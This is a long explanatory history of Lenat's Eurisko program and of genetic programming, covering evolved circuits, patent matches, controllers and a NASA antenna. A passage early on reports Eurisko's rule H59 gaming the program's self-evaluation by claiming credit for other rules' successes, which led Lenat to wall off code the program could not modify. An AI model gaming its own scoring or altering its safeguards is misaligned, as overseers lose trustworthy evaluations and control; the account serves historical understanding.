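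The log of 20 March contains code for learning from this kind of failure. After Eurisko had run for a while, Lenat interrupted it to edit two rules. One was H2, described as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". When the Worth of such a concept had fallen to 175 or less, H2 applied a set of "hindsight" rules to it, to learn from the failure while the evidence still existed, and then deleted it.

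Eurisko proposed a third prohibition for H12, which was never to change the main connective of any slot. All three would have prevented the mistake, so a single failure could not show which was right. The third rule did not survive the program's trials.

By 29 March the program had six rules whose names began with "HAvoid", including HAvoid2AND. They look like prohibitions of this kind, but it is unclear whether Eurisko or Lenat wrote them, and none had a recorded application.

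### The rule that took credit for others' work

H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so good. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This worked because Eurisko evaluated rules partly by what they produced. In the March logs, each task lists the rules that deserve credit for it, and H2 used similar records to find the source of useless concepts. A rule that put its name only on successes would get credit for them but no blame for failures. In Johnson's slightly different account, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and entered itself as their creator. He also mentions mutant heuristics that did little except trigger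 themselves, which put the program into an infinite loop.

The 101-person crews in the wargame exploited a loophole in the game's rules, and the twisted flip-flop came from a bug in the circuit simulator. H59 exploited the way Eurisko rated its own rules. This was harder to fix because those rules could change any of the program's code, including safeguards that Lenat added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

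Lenat did not describe what this code contained. H59 had only written a name in a slot, so locking the code alone would not have stopped it, and the protected part presumably also had to control how Eurisko recorded credit. The solution also limited the original design, in which Eurisko could edit nearly every part of itself in the same way. At least one part of the machinery for judging rules could now be improved only by a person.

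Another rule could have deleted much of what the program had learned. During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Each unit recorded its creator, so the program could have found them easily. But the new heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko chose to delete.

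The rule was nearly right about the average case. If 2 of 298 new heuristics are useful, deleting them all is correct more than 99 percent of the time, but it also removes the useful ones the search was meant to find. Lenat said the problem solved itself by luck. He did not say how many other heuristics Eurisko had already deleted.

### Which subjects suited the program

Eurisko worked in eight areas in all. Lenat wrote that it had found both valuable designs and useful new heuristics in two of them, the wargame and three-dimensional circuits. From this record and AM's, he drew up conditions for a suitable subject:

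- People have explored it as little as possible.
- The program can carry out its experiments or simulate them.
- The search space is too large for a person to go through by hand, but useful designs are common enough for heuristics to find them.
- It has many kinds of objects and operations, with many relations among them.
- It has many good heuristics and no good algorithms. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", fails this condition.
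- There are heuristics for suggesting candidates, rejecting them early and rating them. An algorithm may do one or two of these jobs, but not all three.
- The notation suits the program's operators, so that most changes produce something meaningful.

Lenat came to the condition about notation last and considered it one of the most important, even more necessary than finding new heuristics. He thought the other conditions should hold to an extreme degree if a program is to find heuristics as well as designs. Ideally, the subject would be so new that it had no experts and any useful rule would be a discovery.

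He set the condition about unexplored subjects because he thought people had more insight and a wider range of analogies to draw on. A program would do better in a new subject, where its tirelessness counted for more. His example of this tirelessness was DENDRAL, a chemistry program. Chemists had published supposedly complete lists of the molecular structures that certain formulas allow, and DENDRAL often found structures they had missed.

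Lenat admitted that using these conditions to explain his results was circular, because he had derived them from the same results. He thought that only further work, in new subjects and in greater depth in the old ones, could test them. He does not seem to have published such a test.

Two of Eurisko's smaller projects offer some independent evidence, though neither has published figures. In Go, which people have studied for centuries, Eurisko specialized some general strategies drawn from chess and bridge, such as the feint and the trap, but it never played very well. In a simulation of biological evolution, it identified changes that tended to occur together in improved animals, then made those changes together. One animal got thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reported that evolution progressed quickly with the heuristics and made almost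 no progress with random mutation. This is a gain at level 2, and Lenat had not chosen the subject for its lack of experts, but such rules may be especially well suited to a simulation that rewards matching traits.

### From Eurisko to Cyc

Johnson reported that AM's hit rate fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent after its first 200 discoveries, and that some extra heuristics raised it only slightly. There is no comparable published record for Eurisko. In the paper he revised in October 1982, Lenat described "more and more success" and planned to concentrate on circuit design. Eurisko's stall therefore partly reflects the end of the project, and the evidence that the program itself had slowed down is indirect.

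One reason to expect a slowdown is how much preparation each subject needed. Each of the 146 wargame units took about half a page to describe, so Lenat had entered some 70 pages before the first simulated battle. Circuits required a new notation, about a hundred heuristics and an expert to judge the results. Eurisko also contained very general methods, such as trying candidates and testing them, but few of these produced anything useful, and their Worth fell. Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation. According to an article on LessWrong, this need for new concepts and heuristics in every field was the limit that led him to Cyc.

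Lenat began Cyc in 1984. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and his colleagues were pessimistic about artificial intelligence in the early 1980s, when others in the field were enthusiastic. He argued that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knows very little can learn very little. To understand a sentence about a box in a pen, for example, a reader has to know that a box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" by writing about a million such pieces of knowledge by hand. He later estimated that Eurisko had known roughly ten thousand things, compared with something like a billion for a six-year-old child.

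This was a new explanation for the limits of his programs, which he had earlier blamed on missing heuristics and unsuitable notation. The explanations are compatible, since a program with more knowledge might find better analogies and therefore better heuristics. But a lack of broad knowledge is an odd explanation in the case of the wargame, where Lenat thought Eurisko had benefited from having no common sense.

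Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply Eurisko with general knowledge, according to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Connecting the two and comparing Eurisko's hit rate with and without Cyc would have tested his explanation, but no such experiment seems to exist.

### The recovered source code

For about forty years, other researchers could not check Lenat's account by running Eurisko. He had been open about AM, giving the location of its files in his thesis and telling readers, "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" But he kept Eurisko's code to himself, and when people asked about the programs in later decades, he said he had no copies.

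Copies had survived in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. A password protected Lenat's files there until his death in August 2023. That November, White_Flame, a programmer interested in early AI, searched for the file names printed in the thesis and found AM, Eurisko and files related to the wargame.

The programmer then republished the code. *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* provides the AM files that white-flame extracted from the archive, along with the thesis's description of the original computer. Interlisp alone took up 140,000 of the computer's 256,000 words of main memory, although AM's compiled code could use additional space. AM's runs on these small machines ended for lack of memory.

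By early 2024, a user called seveno4 had Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system from the Xerox machines. Anyone can now install Medley, then compile and run Lenat's program. A setting from 0 to 100 controls how much it prints.

The recovery shows that Eurisko existed as a working program. The logs show that it modified its own heuristics in the way Lenat described, and how many of those modifications were trivial. It is still unclear how much Eurisko contributed to the fleets. *Eurisko lives*, a 2024 post on a Traveller players' forum, reported that the people working on the revival had promised to release the wargame part later. With that part running, somebody could repeat the 1981 search without Lenat's morning reviews and see whether the program arrives at a similar fleet.

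## How genetic programming works

Genetic programming needs much less preparation for a new subject than Eurisko did. The user supplies a list of building blocks, a way to score candidate programs and a few settings. The computer then makes random changes to programs and builds mainly on the ones that score well. It has no rules about the subject to guide these changes, so it has to test a great many programs.

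Genetic programming extends the genetic algorithm, which John Holland described in 1975. A standard genetic algorithm breeds strings of symbols, usually of a fixed length, so the user has to decide in advance how many parts a solution will have. Cramer (1985) bred whole programs instead. In his first language, a program was a list of statements that could call one another. Crossover, which makes a new program by swapping parts between two parents, worked badly on these lists. He then replaced each call with the full statement it referred to, which turned the program into a tree and let crossover swap whole branches. He used the new language to breed programs that multiply numbers, and they appeared 72 percent more often than in his control sample. Koza's 1992 book made the approach widely known.

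### Programs as trees

In Lisp notation, the expression x² + 1 is `(+ 1 (* x x))`. As a tree, it has the plus sign at the top, the constant 1 and a multiplication sign below that, and two x's below the multiplication sign. Koza called operations such as + "functions" and called variables and constants "terminals". This tree has five nodes, made up of two functions and three terminals. A subtree is a node together with everything below it.

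The user's choice of functions and terminals determines the search space. For example, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) note in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* that a program built only from arithmetic, the variable x and the constants 0, 1 and 2 can approximate the exponential function eˣ but never match it exactly.

Koza also required closure, a word that Haase used for a similar condition on discovery programs. In genetic programming, it means that every function must accept any value that another function or a terminal can produce. Ordinary division cannot accept zero as a divisor, so most systems use a protected version that returns 1 in that case. Any subtree can then replace any other, and the new program will always run. It may still be useless, as with AM's changes to long definitions, but the scoring weeds out such programs.

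### The algorithm

A run has these steps:

1. Create a population of random programs from the functions and terminals.
2. Run every program on a set of test cases and calculate its fitness, the score that decides which programs get to reproduce.
3. Select parents at random, with better programs more likely to be chosen.
4. Make a new population by copying some parents, mutating others and combining pairs by crossover.
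5. Repeat from step 2 until a program is good enough or the time runs out, then return the best program found.

To create a random tree, the computer picks a function for the top and then fills each position below it with a random function or terminal. A depth limit stops the tree from growing forever. In half of Koza's starting trees, every branch extended to the limit, while in the rest, branches could stop earlier. He varied the limit to get trees of different sizes.

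Many systems select parents by tournament. The computer draws a few programs at random and picks the best one as a parent. This method uses only the programs' ranking, so one exceptionally good program cannot fill the next generation with its offspring.

In crossover, the computer picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the subtree at the first node with a copy of the subtree at the second. In the usual form of mutation, it replaces a random subtree with a newly created one. Poli and colleagues give typical rates of 90 percent for crossover and about 1 percent for mutation, with copying making up most of the rest. They recommend a population of at least 500 programs and report that most runs last 10 to 50 generations.

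### A worked example

Suppose the target is x² + x + 1, and the computer tests each program at 21 values of x, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The score is the sum of the 21 errors, ignoring their signs, so a lower score is better. Poli and colleagues use a population of only four programs.

| Program | Tree | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | `(- (+ x 1) 0)` | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | `(+ 1 (* x x))` | 11.0 |
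| 2 | `(+ 2 0)` | 17.98 |
| x | `(* x (- -1 -2))` | 28.7 |

The first program lacks the x² term, so its error at each point is x², and these errors add up to 7.7 over the 21 points. The second lacks the x term, so its absolute errors add up to 11.

If each tournament draws two different programs, x + 1 wins half the time, x² + 1 a third of the time, the constant 2 a sixth of the time, and x never. The example uses a different method, which gives even the worst program some chance.

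The next generation also has four programs. The computer copies x + 1 unchanged. It mutates the constant 2 by replacing the 2 in its tree with x/x. The resulting program always returns 1 and has an error of 11.0. A crossover between x + 1 and x produces another copy of x, which doesn't help. The last crossover combines the two best programs into one that solves the problem.

Crossover can produce x² + x + 1 from x² + 1 and x + 1 in several ways. One is to replace the constant 1 in x² + 1 with the whole program x + 1. Another, used in the published example, is to replace either x with x + 1, which gives (x + 1) × x + 1, an equivalent expression. Both trees have five nodes, so there are 25 possible pairs of crossover points, and 6 of them give an exact solution. If every node is equally likely to be chosen, the chance of an exact solution is 24 percent.

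Koza advised choosing functions as crossover points 90 percent of the time, because otherwise crossover often swaps only single terminals. That setting may work well on average, but here it lowers the chance to 9 percent, since all the useful positions in x² + 1 are terminals.

An exact solution after one generation is very unusual. Koza (2004), in *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, describes a more realistic run, with 500 programs per generation and the target x⁴ + x³ + x² + x. The best program in the initial random population was x × eˣ, with a total error of 4.47 over 21 points. By generation 2, the best error was 2.57. In generation 34, after the computer had created about 17,500 programs, one matched the target exactly. It obtained the constant 1 as cos(x − x), which is correct but not something a person would write.

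### How much crossover contributes

The example suggests that crossover works by combining the good parts of two programs, and Koza thought this was the main source of the method's power. He left mutation out of the experiments in his first two books to show that it was not necessary and that the method was more than a random search.

Other researchers tested this by leaving out crossover instead. According to Poli and colleagues, O'Reilly found in 1995 that mutation could do as well as crossover in some cases when a simple search procedure decided which changes to keep. Harries and Smith found in 1997 that searches of this kind outperformed crossover on similar problems. In the same year, Luke and Spector concluded that which method worked better depended on the problem and the details of the system. The evidence for selecting among many random changes is therefore clearer than the evidence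 that crossover is the best way to make them.

### Subroutines that evolve

Basic genetic programming has no way to reuse a good piece of code. If a program needs the same calculation in two places, the calculation has to evolve twice or be copied by chance during crossover. Koza's solution was the automatically defined function, a subroutine that evolves along with the main program. Each candidate has a main tree and one or more subroutine trees. Crossover swaps parts of a subroutine only with parts of the corresponding subroutine in the other parent.

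Suppose the subroutine squares its input. A main program that applies it three times calculates x⁸, and the two trees have 7 nodes in total. Without the subroutine, a tree of multiplications needs 15. For x¹⁶, the totals are 8 nodes with the subroutine and 31 without it. Lenat thought AM had succeeded while useful concepts were short expressions, and subroutines can shorten long expressions.

Koza measured effort by the number of programs the computer must test to have a high probability of finding a solution. One of his test problems was even parity, in which a program receives several true-or-false inputs and must return "true" if an even number of them are true. The results in his 1994 book were:

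| Inputs | Programs tested, without subroutines | Programs tested, with subroutines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 million | 464,000 |
| 6 | 70 million (an estimate, since no run succeeded) | 1.3 million |
| 7 | No figure | 1.4 million |

Subroutines reduced the effort by a factor of 14 with five inputs and by a factor of about 50 with six. In *The role of Hierarchies and Reuse in Genetic Programming*, Koza reported that for all three problems he had tried at several sizes, subroutines helped more as the problem grew. They did not help with very easy problems, and they usually made solutions to the harder ones smaller.

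These problems were well suited to subroutines. Parity consists of one small operation repeated many times, and *Scalable learning in genetic programming using automatic function definition* (Koza, 1994) describes another of its test problems as having considerable regularity and symmetry. Subroutines help less on less regular problems. Evolved programs also often use their subroutines poorly. The main program may never call one, or the subroutine may contain only a single terminal.

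Large parity problems could also be solved without subroutines. Poli, Page and Langdon (1999) did this in *Solving Even-12, -13, -15, -17, -20 and -22 Boolean Parity Problems* by using different forms of crossover and mutation, splitting the population into partly separate groups and testing each program on many inputs at once. A program with 22 inputs has to get about 4 million combinations right, compared with 4,096 for 12 inputs, where Koza had stopped. Better operators could evidently do much of what the subroutines did, but people had to design those operators.

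At first the user had to decide how many subroutines each program would have. Koza later added operations that could change the number during a run. One of them duplicates a subroutine and randomly divides the calls between the original and the copy. The program behaves as before, but the two versions can evolve separately. Koza compared this to gene duplication, where a spare copy of a gene can change without harming the organism and may eventually do something new.

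### Growing a circuit from a tree

*The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* uses each tree as a set of instructions for building a circuit, because current has to flow around a loop and a tree, which has no loops, cannot depict the circuit directly. Koza, Bennett and colleagues borrowed this approach from developmental biology and from Frédéric Gruau's work on growing neural networks.

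Construction starts from a very simple circuit, which the team called an embryo. It has an input, an output, a few fixed resistors, and one or more wires that the instructions can change. Some instructions turn a wire into a component, and others add connections. Here is part of one of their example trees, without the instructions that have no effect on the finished circuit:

```
(C 2.605 (SERIES END (L -0.277 END) (L -0.123 END)))
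```

C turns the wire into a capacitor. The program uses the number as a power of ten, so the capacitor's value is 10^2.605, or about 403 units. SERIES then extends the capacitor into a chain of three parts: the original capacitor, a new wire and a copy of the capacitor. END leaves the original capacitor as it is. The two L instructions turn the new wire and the copy into coils, with values of about 0.53 and 0.75.

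The program allows crossover only between subtrees of the same kind, so numbers can mix only with numbers. Crossover can swap any two sets of building instructions, so a piece that builds a good section of a filter can move to another tree.

### The simulator as the source of fitness

For each tree, the computer builds the circuit, lists its components and connections, and passes the list to SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. In the low-pass filter problem, the circuit had to pass frequencies below 1,000 hertz and block those above 2,000. SPICE calculated the output voltage at 101 frequencies. The ideal output was 1 volt at the low frequencies and 0 volts at the high ones, and the five frequencies in between did not count.

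The fitness was the sum of the deviations from the ideal, and deviations outside the specification counted ten times as much. At a low frequency, for example, the ideal output was 1 volt and anything from 0.97 to 1 volt was acceptable. An output of 0.98 volts added 0.02 to the fitness, and one of 0.95 volts added 0.5. A circuit that SPICE could not simulate received a penalty of 100 million.

Most of the initial random circuits received this penalty because SPICE could not simulate them, but after a few generations it could simulate most of the population. The population had 640,000 circuits, divided equally among 64 processors. In every generation, each processor sent copies of some of its better circuits to its four neighbours. In one run, a filter that met the specification at all 101 frequencies appeared in generation 32, after about 21 million circuits.

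That is a tiny number compared with the 6 × 10¹⁷ ten-component filters counted earlier, and Koza's trees also allowed many more component values. But the search was easier than this comparison suggests, because more than one circuit could succeed. Koza lists eight different filters that fully met the specification.

To evolve a high-pass filter, Koza and colleagues changed only the fitness calculation. The new run produced a filter with capacitors in the line and coils to ground, the standard solution and the reverse of the low-pass arrangement. They stressed that they had given the program no filter theory. But they had chosen coils and capacitors as the only components, designed the starting circuit and set the penalties, so they had done part of the engineering themselves. The same method produced amplifiers and other circuits, some of which matched existing patents.

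### What improves during a run

Standard genetic programming works at level 1 (better designs). The computer uses the same crossover, rates and functions throughout a run. When the run ends, the user keeps the best design, and a run on a new problem starts again from random programs. The test of discarding Eurisko's designs and keeping its rules can't be applied here, because a run produces no rules.

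Users can start a new run from an old solution, which passes on a design but does not improve how the system designs. In such a run, the descendants of a good program placed among random ones quickly fill the population, which leaves crossover little variety to recombine.

Evolved subroutines come closer to level 3, better machinery for finding rules and designs. In one of Koza's low-pass filter runs, the best circuit in the first generation had a single section. By generation 9, the best circuit had two, which its program built by calling one subroutine twice. This resembles the earlier example of a designer that learns to treat a coil and a capacitor as one unit. Crossover could then spread the subroutine through the population and make longer filters easier to find. But the computer kept the subroutine only as part of a program that scored well, and did not carry it over to the next problem.

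A few systems go further. In PushGP, which Lee Spector developed, the evolving programs can contain the code that produces their own offspring.

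## The patented inventions that genetic programming reproduced

In 1996, Koza and his colleagues began publishing circuits designed by genetic programming that matched designs other people had patented decades earlier. They thought patents made a good yardstick because examiners usually work from a written description, at a distance from the inventor, and must find that an invention is new, useful and not obvious to an ordinary practitioner. They argued that if a program later arrives at the same design, its version would have passed the same examination had it come first.

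### Eight criteria for a human-competitive result

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted a machine's result as human-competitive if it met at least one of eight criteria:

- **A.** Someone patented it in the past, or it improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent today.
- **B.** It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new at the time.
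- **C.** It equals or beats a result in an archive that an internationally recognized panel of experts maintains.
- **D.** A journal could publish it as a new scientific result, whether or not a machine produced it.
- **E.** It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people had solved better and better over time.
- **F.** It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field when someone first discovered it.
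- **G.** It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- **H.** It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Some of these criteria are much easier to meet than others. A, B and F allow comparison with earlier standards, so a program could satisfy them in 1996 by matching a filter from 1917. Criterion H does not require a win, and Koza's list includes a simulated robot soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs in 1998.

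Koza compiled the list from the work he knew of. Since 2004, researchers have also been able to enter their results for annual awards, nicknamed the Humies, which began at the field's main conference. Thirty-one of the results on Koza's list won these awards. The awards' website, *Annual "Humies" Awards For Human-Competitive Results Produced By Genetic And Evolutionary Computation*, still invites entries, and its title indicates that the competition is open to evolutionary methods other than genetic programming.

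### What is on the list

Koza counted 76 results by 2010:

| Kind of result | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches a 19th-century patent | 1 |
| Matches a 20th-century patent | 21 |
| Matches a 21st-century patent | 7 |
| New invention that could itself receive a patent | 2 |
| No connection with a patent | 45 |

Four of the seven "21st-century" patents date from 2000. Four of the 21 older matches are to a type of device with many patents, such as the amplifier, rather than to one particular invention.

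Koza co-authored 29 of the 31 results that involve patents, and his group used its own software and parallel computers. Hod Lipson produced one of the other two, a mechanism for drawing a straight line that matches a British patent of 1841. Jianjun Hu and colleagues produced the second, a vibration absorber that matches an American patent of 1911. Other groups produced many of the results that do not involve patents, including Lee Spector's algorithms for quantum computers.

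A device infringes a patent if it has every feature listed in any one of the patent's claims. Some evolved designs infringed the patents on the inventions they matched, while others did the same job with a different structure. In 2003, Koza's group listed 21 earlier inventions that genetic programming had matched, and 11 of the evolved designs infringed. They infringed the patents on ten of the 15 older inventions but only one of the six circuits patented since 2000. In 2005, the group tried six patented lens systems, and the evolved designs again infringed only one.

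Koza explains the low proportion in the two groups of six by noting that a set of specifications usually has many solutions, and the inventor patented only one of them. Nothing in the program favors that one. The age of the patents probably matters too, because those from the 1910s to the 1930s covered basic arrangements that a search is likely to find, whereas recent ones often cover narrow variations.

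### The Campbell filter

George Campbell of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company patented the ladder filter in 1917. It is a series of identical sections, or rungs, each with a coil in the line and a capacitor to ground. Genetic programming reproduced it in the low-pass filter run described earlier.

The values of the coils and capacitors could vary over ten orders of magnitude. The best circuit in the first generation had a single working part, a capacitor that drained some of the signal to ground. By generation 32, the best circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, and Koza judged that it infringed Campbell's patent.

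The ladder was far more accurate than required. A filter that only just met the specification at every frequency would have scored about 1.9 on the fitness measure, where lower is better, and this one scored 0.0078. Koza and colleagues confirmed the result in a second, commercial circuit simulator. They did not report how long the run took. If it took a day, the 64 processors could spend an average of about a quarter of a second of processor time on each of the 21 million circuits.

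The group chose a specification that calls for a fifth-order elliptic filter, a type that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s. Such a filter usually needs seven components, but the evolved ladder has 14. The fitness measure did not reward using fewer components. Another run, which used subroutines, produced Cauer's arrangement.

Koza noticed that successful runs tended to start with a very simple design. In a run that reproduced a telescope eyepiece patented by Albert König in 1940, the best design in the first generation was one lens that roughly focused the light, and the final design had four lenses. A random circuit with several working parts is almost certain to be bad, because every part must be in the right place and have a value that suits the others. A single capacitor is already a poor filter, and each rung added to the circuit improves it. Genetic programming therefore has a good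 chance of finding inventions that work a little when partly built, but would probably have much more difficulty finding one in which no part helps until all the parts are present.

Sometimes the program also found a way to divide a problem. A crossover filter sends low notes to a loudspeaker's woofer and high notes to its tweeter. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter*, a web page that Koza's group published in 2003, describes an evolved circuit that splits almost immediately into two separate filters, one for each output. Otto Zobel had patented this approach in 1925. The group had chosen a starting circuit that did not favour the split, and the fitness measure did not directly reward it.

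### Six circuits from recent patents

Around 2001, the group had 1,000 Pentium II processors and tried patents that were only a year or two old. It chose six analog circuits:

| Circuit | Patent holder | Year | Did the evolved circuit infringe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function generator | Conexant Systems | 2000 | No |
| Variable capacitor with digital control | Lucent Technologies | 2000 | No |
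| Voltage-to-current converter | Mitsumi Electric | 2000 | No |
| Low-voltage balun, which splits a signal into two mirror images | Information and Communications University | 2001 | No |
| High-current load for testing voltage sources | IBM | 2001 | No |
| Tunable filter for microchips | Infineon Technologies | 2001 | Yes |

Each run took about 80 hours, or roughly nine years of work for a single processor. Genetic programming matched the function of all six.

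The cubic function generator produces an output voltage that follows the cube of its input. The group supplied standard components, such as transistors and resistors, and scored each circuit by how far its output differed from the exact cube for four test signals. The group's 2003 book, *Genetic Programming IV*, reports that the best circuit came from generation 182 and had an average error of about 4 millivolts, compared with nearly 7 millivolts for the patented circuit in the same tests. The evolved circuit looked very different from the patented one, so it was a new solution to the problem.

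That measure covered only part of what a chip designer has to consider. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) lists what the group's earlier work had left out. The group had rarely scored circuits on more than four properties. It had not tested them at different temperatures or supply voltages, or accounted for small differences between manufactured parts or the electrical side effects of a circuit's physical layout. Conexant's engineers presumably had to consider all of these, so the evolved circuit's smaller error does not make it a better product.

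### Inventions with a patent of their own

In 2002 the group used the same computers on a problem with no patented invention to reproduce. Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter wanted better controllers, the devices that hold a machine or process (the "plant") at a desired setting, as cruise control does for a car's speed.

The standard type is the PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer must set the strength of each response. In 1942, Ziegler and Nichols published a simple rule for doing this. The engineer increases the response to the present error until the plant swings steadily back and forth, then calculates all three strengths from that setting and the period of the swings. Åström and Hägglund published improved rules in 1995.

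For controllers, the group used standard control engineering operations as building blocks, such as adding, amplifying, integrating and delaying signals. Each program combined them to process the desired setting and the plant's actual output. Earlier runs had reproduced the PID controller, patented in 1939, and a version from 1942 that also responds to the error's second derivative.

The new work produced two inventions. One was a set of tuning rules for PID controllers that outperformed both published sets. The other was three non-PID controllers that outperformed PID controllers tuned with the published rules. The run took 28.8 days on the 1,000 processors, compared with an average of 3.4 days for the group's runs at the time. The three men applied for a patent in July 2002, and the US Patent Office granted it in January 2005, naming them as the inventors.

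A tuning rule is a heuristic, so in this case genetic programming produced a rule for making designs, as Eurisko had done for ships and circuits. But the rule was for engineers to use, and it did not make genetic programming itself better at designing.

### An antenna for NASA

The best-known result from outside Koza's group is an antenna that Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission with three small satellites. In 2004 the antenna won a gold medal at the first Humies, the awards for human-competitive results.

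Their programs were instructions for bending wire. The main instruction added a straight piece of wire of a given length at a given angle, starting where the last piece ended. Koza compared this to how a draftsman would draw an antenna. An antenna simulator could read the resulting list of wires directly.

The team used two evolutionary methods, one that represented antennas as trees of instructions and another that represented them as lists of numbers. They built the best antenna from each and reported that both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna. NASA then changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the antenna requirements. The team adjusted the fitness measure and had new designs in less than a month. NASA launched the satellites with evolved antennas in March 2006.

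The antenna is stronger evidence than most of the patent results because engineers built and tested it, NASA relied on it, and it was compared with a competing design for the same mission rather than with an earlier patent. The credit belongs to evolutionary search in general, though, since an evolutionary method that did not use trees also beat the contractor's antenna.

### What people supplied

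People chose the building blocks and tests for all of these results, which raises the question of how much of the invention was already in those choices. Koza replies that the choices required little expertise. For lenses, the main building block added a surface with a given curvature, at a given distance, followed by a given type of glass, which is what one row of an ordinary optical prescription contains. The group used no theory of optics to choose this building block. The work on circuits, antennas and controllers also used existing notation from those fields.

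This answers the suspicion that the group hid the solutions in the setup, but it understates how much knowledge an engineering notation contains. Generations of engineers had settled on the coil and the capacitor as useful units for building filters. The simulators contain even more. SPICE had 217,000 lines of code, and the group had to modify it considerably before genetic programming could use it. Lenat's choice of circuit language had given Eurisko a similar head start.

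The group also knew that most of its targets were reachable. From a patent, a researcher learns that a solution exists, roughly which components are enough, and that the problem is worth several days of computing. The original inventor lacked this assurance. The controllers and the antenna are the best evidence against this objection, because nobody had the winning designs beforehand. For the six recent circuits, a partial reply is that the group used nearly the same procedure for all of them and succeeded every time.

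No such success rate exists for the whole list, because Koza's review collects successes and does not count the patents or problems on which genetic programming failed. The success rate for patented inventions could be high, as it was for the six circuits, or the list could be the best results from a much larger number of attempts.

Most of the results also exist only in simulation. This is fair in one respect, since patent examiners also usually judge a description without seeing the device. But a real circuit has to work under many conditions, and Koza and colleagues estimated that checking every combination of extremes multiplies the work by at least 2ᴺ for N varying conditions. With five conditions, such as temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing differences, load and input, each circuit needs 32 simulations instead of one, and an 80-hour run would take more than three months.

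Inventing something involves more than matching a patent, because part of an inventor's work is to recognize the problem. Zobel's patent explains that a telephone company could use one long line for both ordinary calls and higher-frequency signals if it could separate them at the other end. The program received this problem already specified as a table of frequencies and desired voltages.

Koza's group thought genetic programming had an advantage because it starts without established beliefs. The group's example was negative feedback, in which an amplifier subtracts a portion of its output from its input to reduce distortion. Harold Black of AT&T thought of this in 1927, when engineers were used to doing the opposite. His American patent took more than nine years, and the British Patent Office treated his application like one for a perpetual-motion machine. When the group gave genetic programming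 a statement of Black's problem, it produced negative feedback. Eurisko had similarly benefited from having no ideas about real warfare. But the group wrote its problem statement after Black's solution had been standard for decades, and knowing the answer may make it easier to write a statement that leads to it.

The group also tested whether the program could avoid known designs. They scored filters both on how well they worked and on how little they resembled Campbell's ladder, and the program produced filters that met the specification with other designs. Together with the controllers and the antenna, these filters are good evidence that genetic programming can produce new designs when given a well-defined problem and a simulator.

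### The artificial-to-intelligence ratio

Koza's group discussed the human contribution in terms of the AI ratio, or artificial-to-intelligence ratio. *Genetic Programming IV* defines this as what the automatic part of a method delivers, divided by the intelligence that people supply to apply the method to a particular problem. In his 2003 conference abstract *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza called the results "high-return", meaning that the ratio was high.

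The book's example of a low ratio is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's play was human-competitive, but engineers had spent years building special chips and software for it. By contrast, Koza's group could switch from evolving a low-pass filter to evolving a high-pass filter by rewriting the fitness measure.

Neither half of the ratio has a unit, so nobody can calculate it, and any estimate depends on what counts as human work. If the human share includes only the work on one new filter, perhaps an afternoon, the ratio is very high. If it also includes SPICE, the circuit-building instructions and the group's years of work on its software, the ratio is much lower, although the group could spread that work over many results. The ratio also leaves out computing time. A method that needs 1,000 processors for a month may have a high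 ratio and still be a poor choice for an engineer who could design the device in a week.

Koza and colleagues deliberately limited human input, an approach they described as "clean hands", because they wanted to demonstrate that evolution could solve a problem with little help. They withheld knowledge that any circuit designer would use, such as common combinations of transistors, and did not even discard circuits that drew enormous currents. A practicing engineer has no reason to work this way, and the group planned to supply such knowledge for industrial circuits.

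Work by Thanwa Sripramong, whose 2001 thesis they cited, suggests how much this could help. He evolved amplifiers with and without a library of small, useful transistor circuits. Without the library, one population of 10,000 was still running after 199 generations and had tested about 2 million circuits. With the library, three populations of 5,000 finished within 18 generations, after testing 80,000 to 95,000 circuits each. The comparison is rough because only one population ran without the library, but the library seems to have cut the search by a factor of at least 20. It also increased the human share of the work, because someone had to know which small circuits to include.

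## Why genetic programming levelled off, and attempts to evolve the evolver

Between 1987 and 2002, Koza's group used five computer systems in succession, each roughly ten times as fast as the one before. Koza compared the machines with the 28 human-competitive results the group produced on them.

| Computer system | Years | Computing power (first machine = 1) | Results | New kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
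| One Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 Transtech processors | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64 Parsytec processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Inventions patented in the 20th century |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits with their physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Inventions patented since 2000 |
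| The same 1,000 processors, running for 29 days | 2002 | About 130,000 | Included above | New patentable inventions |

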